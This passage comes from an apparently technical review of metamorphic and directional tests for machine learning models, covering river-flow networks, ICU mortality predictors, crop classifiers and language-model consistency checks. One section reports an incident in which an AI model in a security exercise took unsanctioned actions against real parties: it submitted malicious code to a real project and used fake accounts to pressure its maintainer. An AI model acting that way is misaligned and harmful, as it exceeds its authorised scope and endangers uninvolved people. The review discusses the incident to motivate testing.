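Their second example, a network that forecasts El Niño from 12 months of ocean and weather data, had no matching adjoint model available, so they averaged the network's sensitivities over 11 El Niño events and compared the result with what oceanographers know. About nine months before an event, the forecast rose with warmer water in the eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds over the tropical Pacific, as expected. It also rose with cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic, which earlier research had linked to El Niño. The pattern persisted when they left out the strongest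 events one at a time, and the sensitivities correctly predicted how the network responded to larger changes.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues describe this as consistency with known physics, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with correct sensitivities. The El Niño result also provides little evidence about extrapolation, because the sensitivities come from recent events. A sensitivity describes the response near one input, so an LSTM can have the right sensitivity to rain in an ordinary storm and almost none near its ceiling. To use this method for extrapolation, a tester has to calculate the sensitivities at extreme inputs and know what they should be there.

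## Clinical models, satellite classifiers and language models

Testers of river and climate models derive most of their expected responses from physics. No comparable law determines how much a faster pulse should raise a patient's risk of dying, or how a new fact should change the answer to a question. Testers can still change an input and predict the direction of the response, but they have to rely on medical experience, logic or the meaning of words, and these predictions are easier to get wrong.

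### Patients who get worse

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested models that use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. Most of the tests used three models built from 21,139 records, 13.2% of them from patients who died. The researchers trained the models on 70% of the records and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The first model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The second was an LSTM, the type of network that hydrologists use for rivers. The third was a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

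The source cases were five real records of patients who survived and had healthy readings. To make a follow-up case, the researchers replaced all 48 hourly readings of one vital sign with random values around a chosen target and left the rest of the record unchanged. They repeated this for every target value that occurs in the data, in steps of one. A follow-up case could therefore describe a patient who breathes 40 times a minute for two days but has healthy blood pressure. In other cases they changed two or six vital signs together, which brought the total to 177,507 cases, including some with changed scores for consciousness.

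They also created 12 synthetic patients who deteriorate gradually. Starting from a healthy record, they repeatedly calculated which small changes to the readings would most increase the LSTM's error, and made those changes. One vital sign worsens in nine of the patients, and three vital signs worsen together in the other three patients. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 were at high risk.

A model detected a dangerous case if its predicted risk exceeded the alarm threshold, which was 0.22 in the main tests.

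| Model | One vital sign dangerous | Several dangerous | Gradual deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% detected | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

The six percentages average 36.5%, so the models missed an average of 63.5% of the steadily dangerous states, though the paper's abstract gives 66%. They missed 56% of the deteriorating patients. The LSTM's better result on those patients may be partly an artefact, because the researchers used the LSTM's own error to construct them. The average risk it predicted for the patients it detected was 0.22 or 0.23, barely enough to raise an alarm.

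A model can miss a case even when its estimate moves in the right direction. The channel-wise LSTM raised its estimate for very rapid breathing, but only to 0.05 on average. Pias and colleagues therefore also ran a directional test, comparing each changed patient's estimated risk with that of the original patient. When six vital signs were all dangerously high, the channel-wise LSTM's estimate rose in over 90% of cases and the LSTM's in about two-thirds. The logistic regression's estimate fell every time. The model had learned negative weights for 13 of the 17 vital signs, so higher readings mostly lowered its estimate.

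The clearest errors involve the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, speech and movement responses. Lower scores mean a more severe loss of consciousness, so a higher score should not raise the predicted risk. For a patient with full scores for eyes and speech, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.01 when the movement score was 1 out of 6, and 0.58 when it was 3. Logistic regression did best on this scale, where only low scores indicate danger.

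### When a worse reading does not mean a higher risk

Most vital signs are dangerous at both ends. Faster breathing raises the risk for someone who already breathes too fast, but lowers it for someone who breathes too slowly. A relation with one fixed direction is therefore false for part of the range. The tester can instead require

risk(v₂) ≥ risk(v₁)

whenever v₂ is further from the normal range than v₁ on the same side. Only the LSTM and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produced the resulting U-shaped curve, and only for systolic blood pressure. The transformer responded more than the LSTM in general, but it still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

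Treatment can reverse the relation between readings and risk in patient records. Doctors act on alarming readings, and *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* notes that early, appropriate treatment is associated with better outcomes in deteriorating patients. Suppose 30% of patients with very low blood pressure would die without treatment, but all of them receive it and only 8% die. Patients with slightly low pressure receive no treatment, and 10% die. A model that learns these outcomes correctly will predict a lower risk for the worse reading and fail the test.

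The expected direction holds for the risk without treatment, but the records reflect the risk under usual care. A tester has to decide which of the two the model should predict. The distinction matters because a doctor who withheld treatment because of the 8% estimate would endanger the patient. The difference between the two risks probably explains little of the failure on the 12 deteriorating patients, because their readings stay in the dangerous range for at least the last 24 hours, so any treatment has evidently not brought them back to normal.

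Some follow-up cases may also be unnatural. Each reading lies within the range of the data, but few real patients have one extreme vital sign for two days while all the others stay healthy. Pias and colleagues measured how much the data sets differed with the Wasserstein distance, which indicates how far the values of one data set would have to move to match those of another. The distance from the training data was 12.4 for the ordinary held-out data and 33.4 for the cases with several dangerous vital signs. They considered poor performance on such cases somewhat expected, but unacceptable in a hospital, where similar patients could arrive. Training on more copies or synthetic variants of the patients who died helped little, because those patients cover only a small part of the dangerous range.

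The same study tested models of five-year cancer survival, where choosing an absolute threshold is a problem. The researchers expected an alarm for any substantial sign of cancer, including breast tumours smaller than 20 mm. But everyone in the data had breast cancer and only 12.7% died within five years, so a high predicted survival for a small tumour is probably right. The neural network raised no alarm for tumours of any size, which is more worrying for those above 50 mm. A directional test does not depend on where the alarm should start, because it requires only that a more severe cancer never raises predicted survival. The network failed this test for tumour grade. In cases built from patients who had died, it raised an alarm for 65.8% at grade 3 but only 63.9% at the more aggressive grade 4. The data contained 81,749 patients with grade 3 and only 3,002 with grade 4.

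### Green fields classified as bare soil

Satellite images allow relations that are closer to physics. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light and absorb red light, so researchers measure vegetation with the index

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

A field that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has an NDVI of 0.8, while bare soil is usually much closer to zero.

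*From Principles to Practice*, published in August 2026, describes tests of a transformer that identifies crops from a season of images. The researchers used four relations, with 5,000 pairs of inputs for each.

| Relation | Violations before repair |
|---|---|
| Shifting the image dates by 7 days leaves the prediction stable | 18.3% |
| Changing the brightness of all bands by 5% leaves the main class unchanged | 21.4% |
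| Neighbouring pixels in one field get the same label | 9.1% |
| A field with high NDVI all season is never bare soil | 47.2% |

These failures were not visible in the model's overall accuracy. Its mean intersection over union was 0.841, where 1 is perfect. This measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by the total area they cover.

The fourth relation, which the researchers call NDVI monotonicity, limits a single prediction rather than comparing the outputs for two inputs. It also depends on what counts as bare soil. The closest of the study's nine classes is "other/fallow", and a fallow field full of weeds can be green all season. If the researchers counted that class as bare soil, some of the violations may have been correct predictions.

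The researchers accepted a model if its overall violation rate was at most 10%. They describe this limit as a quarter of the average rate before repair, but a quarter of 24.1% is about 6%. The repaired model's overall rate was 3.8%, which is below both limits.

The repair had two parts. For the date and brightness relations, the researchers added failed examples to the training data and retrained the model. For the vegetation relation, they added a fixed rule that corrects the model's output whenever it labels a persistently green field as bare soil. The overall rate is the average of the four rates, so if the rule removes every violation of its relation, it alone reduces the total to

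(18.3 + 21.4 + 9.1 + 0) / 4 = 12.2%.

More than half of the improvement therefore probably came from the rule. It prevents one impossible output, but the underlying network may still misclassify green fields in ways that the rule does not cover. Including this repair stage lowered the intersection over union from 0.828 to 0.819, or about one percentage point.

In a second experiment, the researchers applied similar relations to a model that maps flood risk around Chelmsford in England. Most violations occurred between neighbouring pixels at the edge of built-up areas. The researchers smoothed the predictions, which reduced the violation rate from 21.8% to 5.2%.

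We can learn little about extrapolation from either experiment. A shift of one week or a 5% change in brightness produces an image much like those in the training data, so the failures are errors on ordinary inputs. To test extrapolation, the researchers would have needed to make larger changes, such as a growing season that starts a month earlier than any on record, and work out which crops could still look the same.

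### Edits that must change the answer

Someone testing a language model can often derive the expected response from the text itself. Suppose the problem is "Anna has 12 apples and Ben has 5 fewer. How many does Ben have?" The answer is 7. If the tester changes "fewer" to "more", the answer becomes 17, and a model that repeats a memorised 7 fails.

This edit, which must change the answer, complements an edit that must leave it the same. The two types of edit catch different failures. A model that guesses, for example, will usually give a new answer after any edit, so it will usually pass the first test but fail the second.

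| What the model does | Harmless edit | Must-change edit |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | pass | pass |
| Repeats a memorised answer | pass | fail |
| Guesses anew each time | fail | pass |

*Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, published in October 2026, used both types to detect wrong answers without knowing the right ones. The researchers ran five models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on 300 problems from each of three sets: school mathematics in English, the same problems in Korean, and competition mathematics. This gave 4,497 usable answers. Fixed rules generated the edits. The harmless edit added a sentence saying that all quantities are exactly as given. The must-change edits reversed a comparison, swapped "largest" and "smallest", or doubled a number.

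The harmless edit was far better than the must-change edits at indicating whether the original answer was right. It changed the models' answer in 71.8% of cases where the original answer was wrong, and in only 8.9% where it was right. After a must-change edit, the models kept their answer in 11.4% of cases where it had been wrong and 10.3% where it had been right. The AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, was 0.759 for the harmless edit and 0.516 for the must-change edits, where 0.5 is chance.

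Wrong answers in this study apparently came more often from unstable reasoning than from memorised solutions. The must-change edits also had defects. Doubling a number has no effect if the number is irrelevant to the question, and reversing a comparison can leave a problem with no solution. Nobody solved the edited problems to check them, so some of the 10.3% may be cases where the model was right to keep its answer. The test also required only that the answer change, so a wrong new answer would pass. In the apples example, a stricter test would require the answer 17, but the tester would then need to know the correct answer.

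Despite these weaknesses, the edits were useful when combined with other signals, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.863. The researchers used it to decide which answers to give at once and which to put to a vote among further attempts by the same model. The accuracy of the answers given rose from 69.5% to 85.8%, while the system declined to answer about 19% of the problems.

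### Questions whose answers nobody can check

The mathematical problems had known answers, so the researchers could measure how well the edits worked. Many questions put to language models have answers that are disputed or not yet known. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr addressed such questions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), testing a chess engine on equivalent positions and language models on forecasts and legal judgments. In one directional test, they added a felony to a defendant's criminal record, which should not make bail more likely. They found a case in which the model granted bail only after they added the felony.

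For forecasts, logic supplies the relations:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(event by 2030) ≤ P(event by 2035)

These relations hold for every event, so the tester doesn't have to check where they apply, only that the questions are worded precisely. The second relation is directional, because extending the deadline must not lower the probability. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4, then a leading language model, broke a similar rule by predicting sports records that got worse over time.

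Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). They measured an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins, collecting $1.20 in total. At most one candidate can win, so the trader pays out no more than $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. More consistent forecasters also tended to prove more accurate once the outcomes were known. But a model that answers 50% to every question is useless as a forecaster, even though it satisfies both formulas above.

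### An attack replayed in simulation

Researchers studying AI agents' behaviour make similar comparisons under other names. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the attack caused no real-world harm.

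AISI then replayed the incident in simulation. In one version, the researchers told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. This should have made an attack less likely, but *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall. In metamorphic testing terms, the original scenario is the source case, the scenario with the added statement is the follow-up case, and the output is the share of runs with an attack. The expected sign is −1. An unchanged rate has a margin of zero, so the model would pass a weak sign test, and only a test that requires a decrease would detect the problem.

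Comparing the model's answers with its actions is a consistency check. A replay can also serve as a directional test. After the tester adds a statement that the target is a real person with no part in the exercise, the share of runs with an attack should fall. The test has to require a decrease, or a model unaffected by the statement will pass.

### Where the training data of a language model end

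It is hard to tell whether any of these tests of language models involved extrapolation. Hydrologists can look up the wettest day in their training data and see whether a test goes beyond it, but companies rarely publish the text on which they train a language model, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read. A problem that looks new may have a close copy in that text, in which case the model can reproduce the solution without extrapolating.

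Even with the full training data, a tester would need a way to measure an input's distance from it, because almost every long message is a new combination of words, just as almost every year of daily weather is new to a river model. Counting shared words would place the two versions of the apple problem close together, although their answers differ, and would place a problem far from its own translation. A measure based on meaning would do the opposite. Training also happens in stages, so the training text may describe a situation that the model was never trained to act in.

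A tester can instead vary something that probably correlates with the amount of relevant training data, such as the language. In the study of small language models, the harmless edit changed 12.2% of the answers in English and 31.2% of the answers to the same problems in Korean. Three of the five models accounted for nearly all of the increase. In the smallest model, which specialises in mathematics and solved only 8.4% of the Korean problems, the rate was 68 percentage points higher in Korean than in English. This looks like poor extrapolation, but the translation and the way the model splits Korean text into tokens could also have contributed.

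Testers can better control for memorisation by using problems written after a model's training ended, though these may still resemble older ones. They can also use input length to test extrapolation. If a developer trained a model only on sums of up to 20 numbers, a sum of 40 numbers is outside the training range in at least that respect, and adding a positive number to the list must still increase the total.

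## Models built or trained to pass

A developer whose model fails a directional test can change the model until it passes. The developer can restrict the network's weights so that its output can move in only one direction, build conservation of water into the network, replace most of the network with physical equations, or train it on pairs of original and changed inputs. A model that obeys one relation by design may still respond wrongly in other ways, so passing the test does not mean that it extrapolates better.

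### Weights with a fixed sign

A small network with one layer of hidden units computes

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ · σ(aⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ),

where σ is a function that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh. If x₁ is rainfall, the output changes with rainfall at the rate

∂f/∂x₁ = Σⱼ vⱼ · σ′ⱼ · wⱼ₁,

where σ′ⱼ is the slope of σ at unit j. This slope is never negative. If the developer allows only positive or zero values for vⱼ and wⱼ₁, no term in the sum can be negative, so more rain can never lower the output. For an input that should lower the output, the developer makes wⱼ₁ negative or zero instead. The guarantee covers every possible input, including the most extreme, because it follows from the weights and not from the training data.

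However, it covers only the direction of the response. A tanh network of this kind still levels off in heavy rain, so it passes a weak sign test even though it barely responds. With ReLU units, if every vⱼ is positive, the response can only get steeper as an input rises, so the network cannot learn a response that levels off, such as evaporation from soil that is already wet. Combining several types of unit avoids this problem.

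In an LSTM, the developer also has to keep the memory values from becoming negative, because the gates multiply them. If a memory value is negative, a larger forget gate makes the next day's value lower, even when all the weights are positive.

The constraint also applies where the relation is false. A network whose predicted flow can never rise with temperature cannot represent snowmelt in warm weather, so it would fit mountain rivers badly. The developer could apply the constraint only to snow-free catchments, or to evaporation instead of flow.

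### Networks that conserve water

The mass-conserving LSTM, which Hoedt and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the memory values with stores of water in millimetres. Each day it performs three steps:

1. It divides the day's rain among the stores, in fractions that add up to 1.
2. It moves water between the stores, again in fractions that add up to 1.
3. It releases a fraction of the water in each store and keeps the rest for the next day.

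Water released from one store, the "trash cell", leaves the catchment as evaporation or another loss, and water released from the others becomes river flow. If the stores hold 50 mm of water and 10 mm of rain falls, then flow, losses and remaining storage must add up to 60 mm. Unlike in an ordinary LSTM, the flow has no fixed ceiling, because all the rain has to enter the stores and a bigger storm leaves more water to release.

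Conservation does not determine how the network responds to warming. The fractions depend on temperature, so in warmer air the network could send less water to the trash cell and more to the river. Wi and Steinschneider therefore added a second constraint in their study of the Great Lakes. If the trash cell releases more than the day's potential evapotranspiration (PET), the excess goes to the river:

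Q = h₁ + … + hₙ₋₁ + max(0, hₙ − PET),

where hᵢ is the water released from store i and store n is the trash cell. If the trash cell releases 5 mm and PET is 3 mm, the river receives the other 2 mm.

The table gives median results for the 71 catchments that they left out of training. The conceptual models used settings from nearby catchments.

| Model | NSE, 2000–2010 | NSE, 2011–2017 | Error in low flows, 2011–2017 |
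|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.68 | 27% |
| Conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Conserving LSTM with PET limit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 44% |
| Three conceptual models | 0.48–0.50 | 0.47–0.50 | 47–60% |

The constraints lowered Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) by 0.02 to 0.05 and made predictions of low flows noticeably worse, but both constrained networks remained far more accurate than the conceptual models.

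Conservation alone did not correct the response to 4 °C of warming. The conserving LSTM, like the ordinary one, predicted similar losses of flow whether the researchers calculated PET with the Hamon or the Priestley–Taylor formula. Only the version with the PET limit predicted a much smaller loss with Priestley–Taylor than with Hamon, and its predictions were close to those of the conceptual models with both formulas.

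The PET limit still does not guarantee that predictions change in the right direction, because warming raises the maximum for evaporation without forcing evaporation itself to rise. The network with the limit was one of the three that wrongly predicted more flow in some catchments after Wi and Steinschneider updated the climate attributes. The limit did not correct the timing of snowmelt either. In all three networks, the shift toward earlier seasonal flow was about a week smaller than in the conceptual models.

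In 2022, they had tried a looser approach, giving an LSTM the output of a process-based model as an extra input. This removed some of the wrong increases in flow, but the result depended on which process-based model they used.

### Conservation and biased rainfall data

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that conservation might make predictions worse, because errors in rainfall and flow records can make water seem to appear or vanish. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls in a year, 580 mm evaporates and 420 mm reaches the river, but the rainfall record says 1,100 mm. A conserving LSTM can send the extra 100 mm to the trash cell and still predict the right flow. If PET is 600 mm, the version with the PET limit can lose only 600 mm, so over the long run it has to predict a flow of at least 500 mm.

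Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested Beven's suggestion on 531 American catchments using two data sets, Daymet and NLDAS, that give different rainfall totals. Daymet probably overestimates rainfall in the east. The table shows the median NSE in years left out of training.

| Rainfall data | LSTM | Conserving LSTM | Conceptual model |
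|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation generally harms prediction but explains little of the gap between LSTMs and conceptual models. The evidence for harm is thin, because a difference of 0.01 is within the uncertainty of the medians, and on a related score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, the conserving network did better in 282 catchments with NLDAS and worse in 249. By one measure, however, the ordinary LSTM's predictions contained more information about the measured flow with both data sets, at 0.40 against 0.37 and 0.39 against 0.37.

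The second conclusion is much better supported. With Daymet, conservation can account for only about 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the LSTM and the conceptual model. The conserving network also handled the biased rainfall, probably in part because its trash cell can absorb a surplus. A stricter constraint such as the PET limit leaves less room for absorbing a surplus. It also treats all losses as evaporation, which is wrong where people withdraw water or where water flows out underground.

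### Five checkpoints of one network

HydroTuring includes a different conserving network, the mass-conserving perceptron, saved at five points during training. All five versions closed the water budget to within 0.001% of the rainfall. Their other results varied with the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Epoch | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 of 20 | 5 |
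| 27 | 18 of 20 | 2 |
| 619 | 17 of 21 | 4 |
| 2,707 | 14 of 20 | 6 |
| 2,999 | 14 of 20 | 6 |

Longer training did not bring the network closer to physical behaviour. At epoch 2,707, doubling a storm raised runoff by 1.17 times the added rain. This exceeds the test's limit of 1.05 but does not violate conservation, since the extra runoff could have come from stored water or reduced evaporation. The same version's runoff still varied by 11.7% after years of constant weather.

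Four of the five versions failed the test that compares the same storm on a wet and a dry catchment, which the flood-forecasting LSTM had passed easily. Three of them produced only 0.1 to 0.4 mm more runoff on the wet catchment, below the minimum of 1.2 mm, and the fourth, from epoch 2,707, produced 2.3 mm less. Conservation therefore does not make a network better at relations about how it divides the water.

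Li and colleagues suggest that developers run the tests on saved checkpoints and choose among them by physical consistency as well as fit to measured flow. Here, that would favour the epoch 27 checkpoint if it also fits well enough.

### Physical equations with learned parameters

A differentiable model calculates flow with physical equations and uses a neural network only to set their parameters. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, built one around HBV, a conceptual model that Reichert and colleagues also used. An LSTM takes a catchment's attributes and weather and outputs HBV's parameters, such as how strongly runoff depends on soil moisture. HBV then calculates the flow. Because the software can differentiate every equation, it can trace the error in the flow back to the LSTM's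 weights and adjust them without needing correct values for the parameters.

This design conserves water and fixes the direction of many responses, as long as the parameters stay the same. But in some versions, the network changes two of the parameters every day according to the weather. Warming then affects the flow in two ways, through the equations and through the changed parameters, and the two effects could have opposite signs.

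Feng and colleagues compared the differentiable model with an LSTM in American catchments they left out of training. When they left out random catchments, the two models were about equally accurate, with a median NSE of 0.64 for the differentiable model and 0.65 for the LSTM. When they left out whole regions, so that the nearest training catchments were far away, the differentiable model was more accurate, with a median NSE of 0.59 compared with 0.55 for the LSTM.

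The difference was larger for ten-year trends. With whole regions left out instead of random catchments, the LSTM's R² for the trend in annual flow fell from 0.87 to 0.64, while the differentiable model's stayed at about 0.88. For the trend in high flows, the LSTM's R² fell from 0.76 to 0.27, while the differentiable model's stayed at about 0.77.

These results are the best evidence here that built-in physics improves extrapolation, because Feng and colleagues could check the predictions against measurements. But they cover new places in the climate of the 1990s, and a much warmer climate may pose different problems. The differentiable model also predicted trends in low flow less well than the LSTM when random catchments were left out, probably because HBV treats groundwater too simply. It was also more sensitive to the choice of rainfall data, since it cannot correct a biased total.

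Li and colleagues ran a later differentiable model, also based on HBV, on HydroTuring. It passed the extreme-rain and warming tests, which the flood-forecasting LSTM had failed, but it failed six others, three of which the LSTM had also failed.

| Change | Limit | LSTM | Differentiable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weather in hourly and daily steps | Runoff differs by at most 10% of the rain | 73.8% | 12.1% |
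| Snow falls as rain instead | Runoff differs by at most 5% of the rain | 8.4% | 34.8% |
| Storm added | No later reduction in runoff | 0.18 mm per day | 0.28 mm per day |

In another test, the model produced 10,040 mm of runoff after only 8,686 mm of rain, a difference far greater than the soil could have supplied. The model also failed when the researchers changed the catchment's area, apparently because its river channel parameters suited only one catchment size.

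### A process-based model as accurate as an LSTM

Constraining a model need not make it much less accurate if its equations are good enough. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) describes a process-based model called CaRT⁺, which has 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network in its daily calculation. Two of its three laws are that water is conserved and that it flows only from higher to lower potential, which fixes the direction of every flow between stores. The third describes how the varied parts of a catchment combine into a few stores. Xia started from a simpler model and improved it step by step with the help of AI agents, which could change it only in ways the laws allow.

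The table compares the median NSE in years left out of training with that of two types of LSTM that received the same inputs.

| Catchments | CaRT⁺ | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 and 0.862 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 and 0.753 |

The model's lead on the Australian catchments is the most impressive result, because they are drier and were not used to develop it. However, averages of three LSTMs still beat averages of three versions of CaRT⁺ by 0.003 to 0.012.

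These scores measure the fit to recorded flow, so they do not show how the model would respond to a warmer climate. Fixing the direction of each internal flow does not fully determine that response either, because the laws allow the weather to change how easily water moves between stores. CaRT⁺ would still need the same directional tests as an LSTM.

### Training on changed pairs

A developer can also leave the model's structure alone and penalise wrong responses during training. If m(x) is the margin for source case x and τ is the tolerance, the quantity to minimise becomes

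average squared error + λ · average of max(0, τ − m(x)).

With τ = 0.1, a margin of −0.2 adds a penalty of 0.3 before weighting, and a margin of 0.5 adds none. Only the first term needs measured flows, so the second can be computed for weather that has never occurred. The developer chooses the weight λ based on how much accuracy they are willing to give up for a smaller penalty.

Training on pairs works with any network the developer can train, but it guarantees nothing for inputs outside those pairs. A model trained on pairs with 1 °C of warming may still respond wrongly to 4 °C of warming. The pairs also have to fall within the domain of validity, or the model will learn, for example, that warm weather never melts snow.

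Changing the training data can have a similar effect without a penalty term. The LSTM of Reichert and colleagues reversed its response to warming when they trained it only on low-elevation catchments. The satellite classifier's developers retrained it partly on cases it had failed. Climate researchers can also simulate the correct output for a changed input, as they did for ACE, whereas hydrologists usually know only the direction in which the output should change.

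### What a pass is worth after training

Once a developer has used a relation to build or train a model, passing a test of that relation is weak evidence of what else the model has learned. If a network is built to conserve water, passing a water-balance test mainly shows that the code works. If a developer penalised wrong responses to warming during training, a pass on new weather shows that the training carried over to that weather, but the model may have learned only this one rule.

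Li and colleagues acknowledge that even with HydroTuring's freshly generated weather, a developer can still tune a model to the published rules. They therefore let evaluators add private tests with unpublished rules and tolerances. The measured values in their results also help readers spot a model that barely passes.

A developer can restore some of the test's independence from training by holding back entire relations. For example, the developer could train a river model to respond correctly to more rain and warmer air, then test whether it predicts more runoff when a storm falls on wet ground than on dry. A test with 20% more rain would add little if the training pairs already included 10% more rain, because the two relations are nearly the same.

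Test data can be less independent of a model than they appear. Wi and Steinschneider checked their networks against satellite-based estimates of evaporation, which they had not used in training. The network with the PET limit matched these estimates about as well as the best conceptual models, and the conserving network without the limit did much worse. This result is not fully independent support for the limit, because the satellite product calculates evaporation partly from Priestley–Taylor PET, and the network received PET from the same formula as both an input and a limit. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared formula.

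Held-back relations also lose their value if the developer uses them to choose between models. Suppose that five versions of a model each have a 30% chance of passing a held-back test by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

A developer who picks the version that passes needs another relation, unused until then, to find out whether the choice was any good.

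## What passes and failures leave unsettled

A model may predict badly even if it passes a directional test that its developer never used, and a sound model can fail such a test. Passing leaves the most doubt about whether the size of the model's response is right, because many tests check only its direction.

### Direction without size

In the snowy catchments that Reichert and colleagues tested, the LSTM and both conceptual models passed, but their responses differed in size. In a typical catchment at intermediate altitude, all three responded almost identically to extra rain and warmer air during the first half of the year. In the second half, the LSTM's responses were smaller and smoother than those of the conceptual models, which still agreed with each other. Retraining the LSTM on low-lying catchments corrected the sign of its response to warming there, but this response was also generally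 smaller and smoother than that of the conceptual models.

The size of a predicted change can matter as much as its sign. If one model predicts that a river will lose 2% of its water and another predicts 10%, both pass a test that checks for a decrease, but a reservoir operator might need to act only on the second prediction.

Physical limits can narrow the range. In a catchment without snow, long-term evaporation should not rise by more than potential evapotranspiration (PET) does. If warming adds 30 mm a year to PET, annual flow should fall by 0 to 30 mm. This rules out a predicted fall of 60 mm, but predictions of 5 mm and 25 mm both remain possible.

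Comparisons with other evidence can further narrow what a test leaves unsettled. The national LSTM correctly predicted a loss of flow, but Wi and Steinschneider judged its 25% loss unrealistically large, and pairs of real catchments suggested why. Without such evidence, the tester can report the range of responses among the models that passed. Reichert and colleagues treat a wide range as a reason for caution about all the predictions.

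### Changes that nobody tried

A pass covers only the changes tested. Reichert and colleagues' LSTM responded correctly to 10% more rain in all 12 catchments. Baste and colleagues' Swiss LSTMs also predicted more flow in larger storms, but their response flattened in the most extreme ones. The networks were different, but they were all LSTMs, so a pass with 10% more rain is poor evidence that a model will respond correctly to a storm twice as large as any on record.

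A pass does provide some evidence about similar changes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) examined how the predicted flow in German catchments changes as small disturbances to the weather grow. In one catchment they studied closely, the researchers fitted a straight line to each day's response, and the median R² was above 0.99 for both an LSTM and the conceptual model HBV. Over this small range, the response to one disturbance predicts the response to a slightly larger one of the same pattern. The researchers warn that this is only a local approximation, since an LSTM's output eventually levels off.

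Passing many different tests is better evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate. Li and colleagues describe passing HydroTuring as necessary for physical consistency but not sufficient for accurate prediction. For example, a model could conserve water and respond to every change in the right direction, but set the soil's water capacity at half its true value. It could pass every test and still predict floods after storms that the real soil would absorb.

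Some passes also provide little information because nearly every model achieves them. Twelve of HydroTuring's 37 tests failed none of the 32 models, and three of those 12 have not yet scored any submitted model. A model can also report an invented store of water that makes its budget balance. Tests that compare two runs make this harder, because the invented store would have to respond plausibly to each change, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it remains possible.

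### Errors that experts and models share

Hydrologists build conceptual models from much the same knowledge they use to predict the right response, so the models and the predictions can agree and both be wrong. For example, experts expect warming to reduce flow in a lowland catchment if the vegetation stays the same. Conceptual models usually assume that it does, because their parameters do not change with the climate. But if warming killed part of the forest, evaporation could fall and the river could carry more water. A machine learning model that had learned this from warmer catchments would correctly predict the higher flow and so fail the test.

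Some evidence suggests that real catchments can depart from simple expectations. Reichert and colleagues point to parts of northern Asia where temperature and runoff both increased without a significant trend in precipitation, and suggest that changes in snow cover and vegetation may be responsible. Several conditions changed together in these past trends, so they do not refute the lowland relation, but they do show why agreement with a conceptual model does not prove that a prediction is correct.

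Other hydrologists also question whether traditional models remain reliable in a different climate. Martel, Brissette and colleagues note that these models rely on simplified processes and a limited number of parameters, and compare them with LSTMs under strong warming. ENN's *AI Improves Flood Projections Under Climate Change* reports on a Cornell University study by Sandeep Poudel and colleagues, which found that existing flood models become less reliable as the climate changes. It recommends supplementing physics-based models with AI models.

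The best way to depend less on experts is to compare different types of model and different training runs of the same model. Reichert and colleagues call the disagreement among their LSTMs an "objective" problem because it does not depend on what experts expect.

But this comparison can only expose errors on which the models disagree. If the experts, the conceptual models and every version of the LSTM make the same mistake, the test passes and nobody has a reason to investigate. A shared mistake is less likely because an LSTM learns from measurements instead of hydrologists' equations, but it is still possible because those measurements come from the past climate, and so, largely, do the experts' expectations.

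### Failures caused by the inputs

A model can fail because the test inputs are strange, even if it has learned a physical law well enough for real rivers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is hard to rule out in HydroTuring, because most of its tests use an invented catchment and the generated weather does not match the climate of any measured river.

The adapter that connects a model to HydroTuring can also cause a failure. In the early trial where a measure of seasonality was missing, filling it in with one reasonable value lowered the coefficient of variation of runoff (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from 1.1 to 0.07. Several of HydroTuring's tests require a coefficient of at least 0.1, to catch models whose flow hardly varies. This would explain why the choice of value changed two verdicts even though the model was the same.

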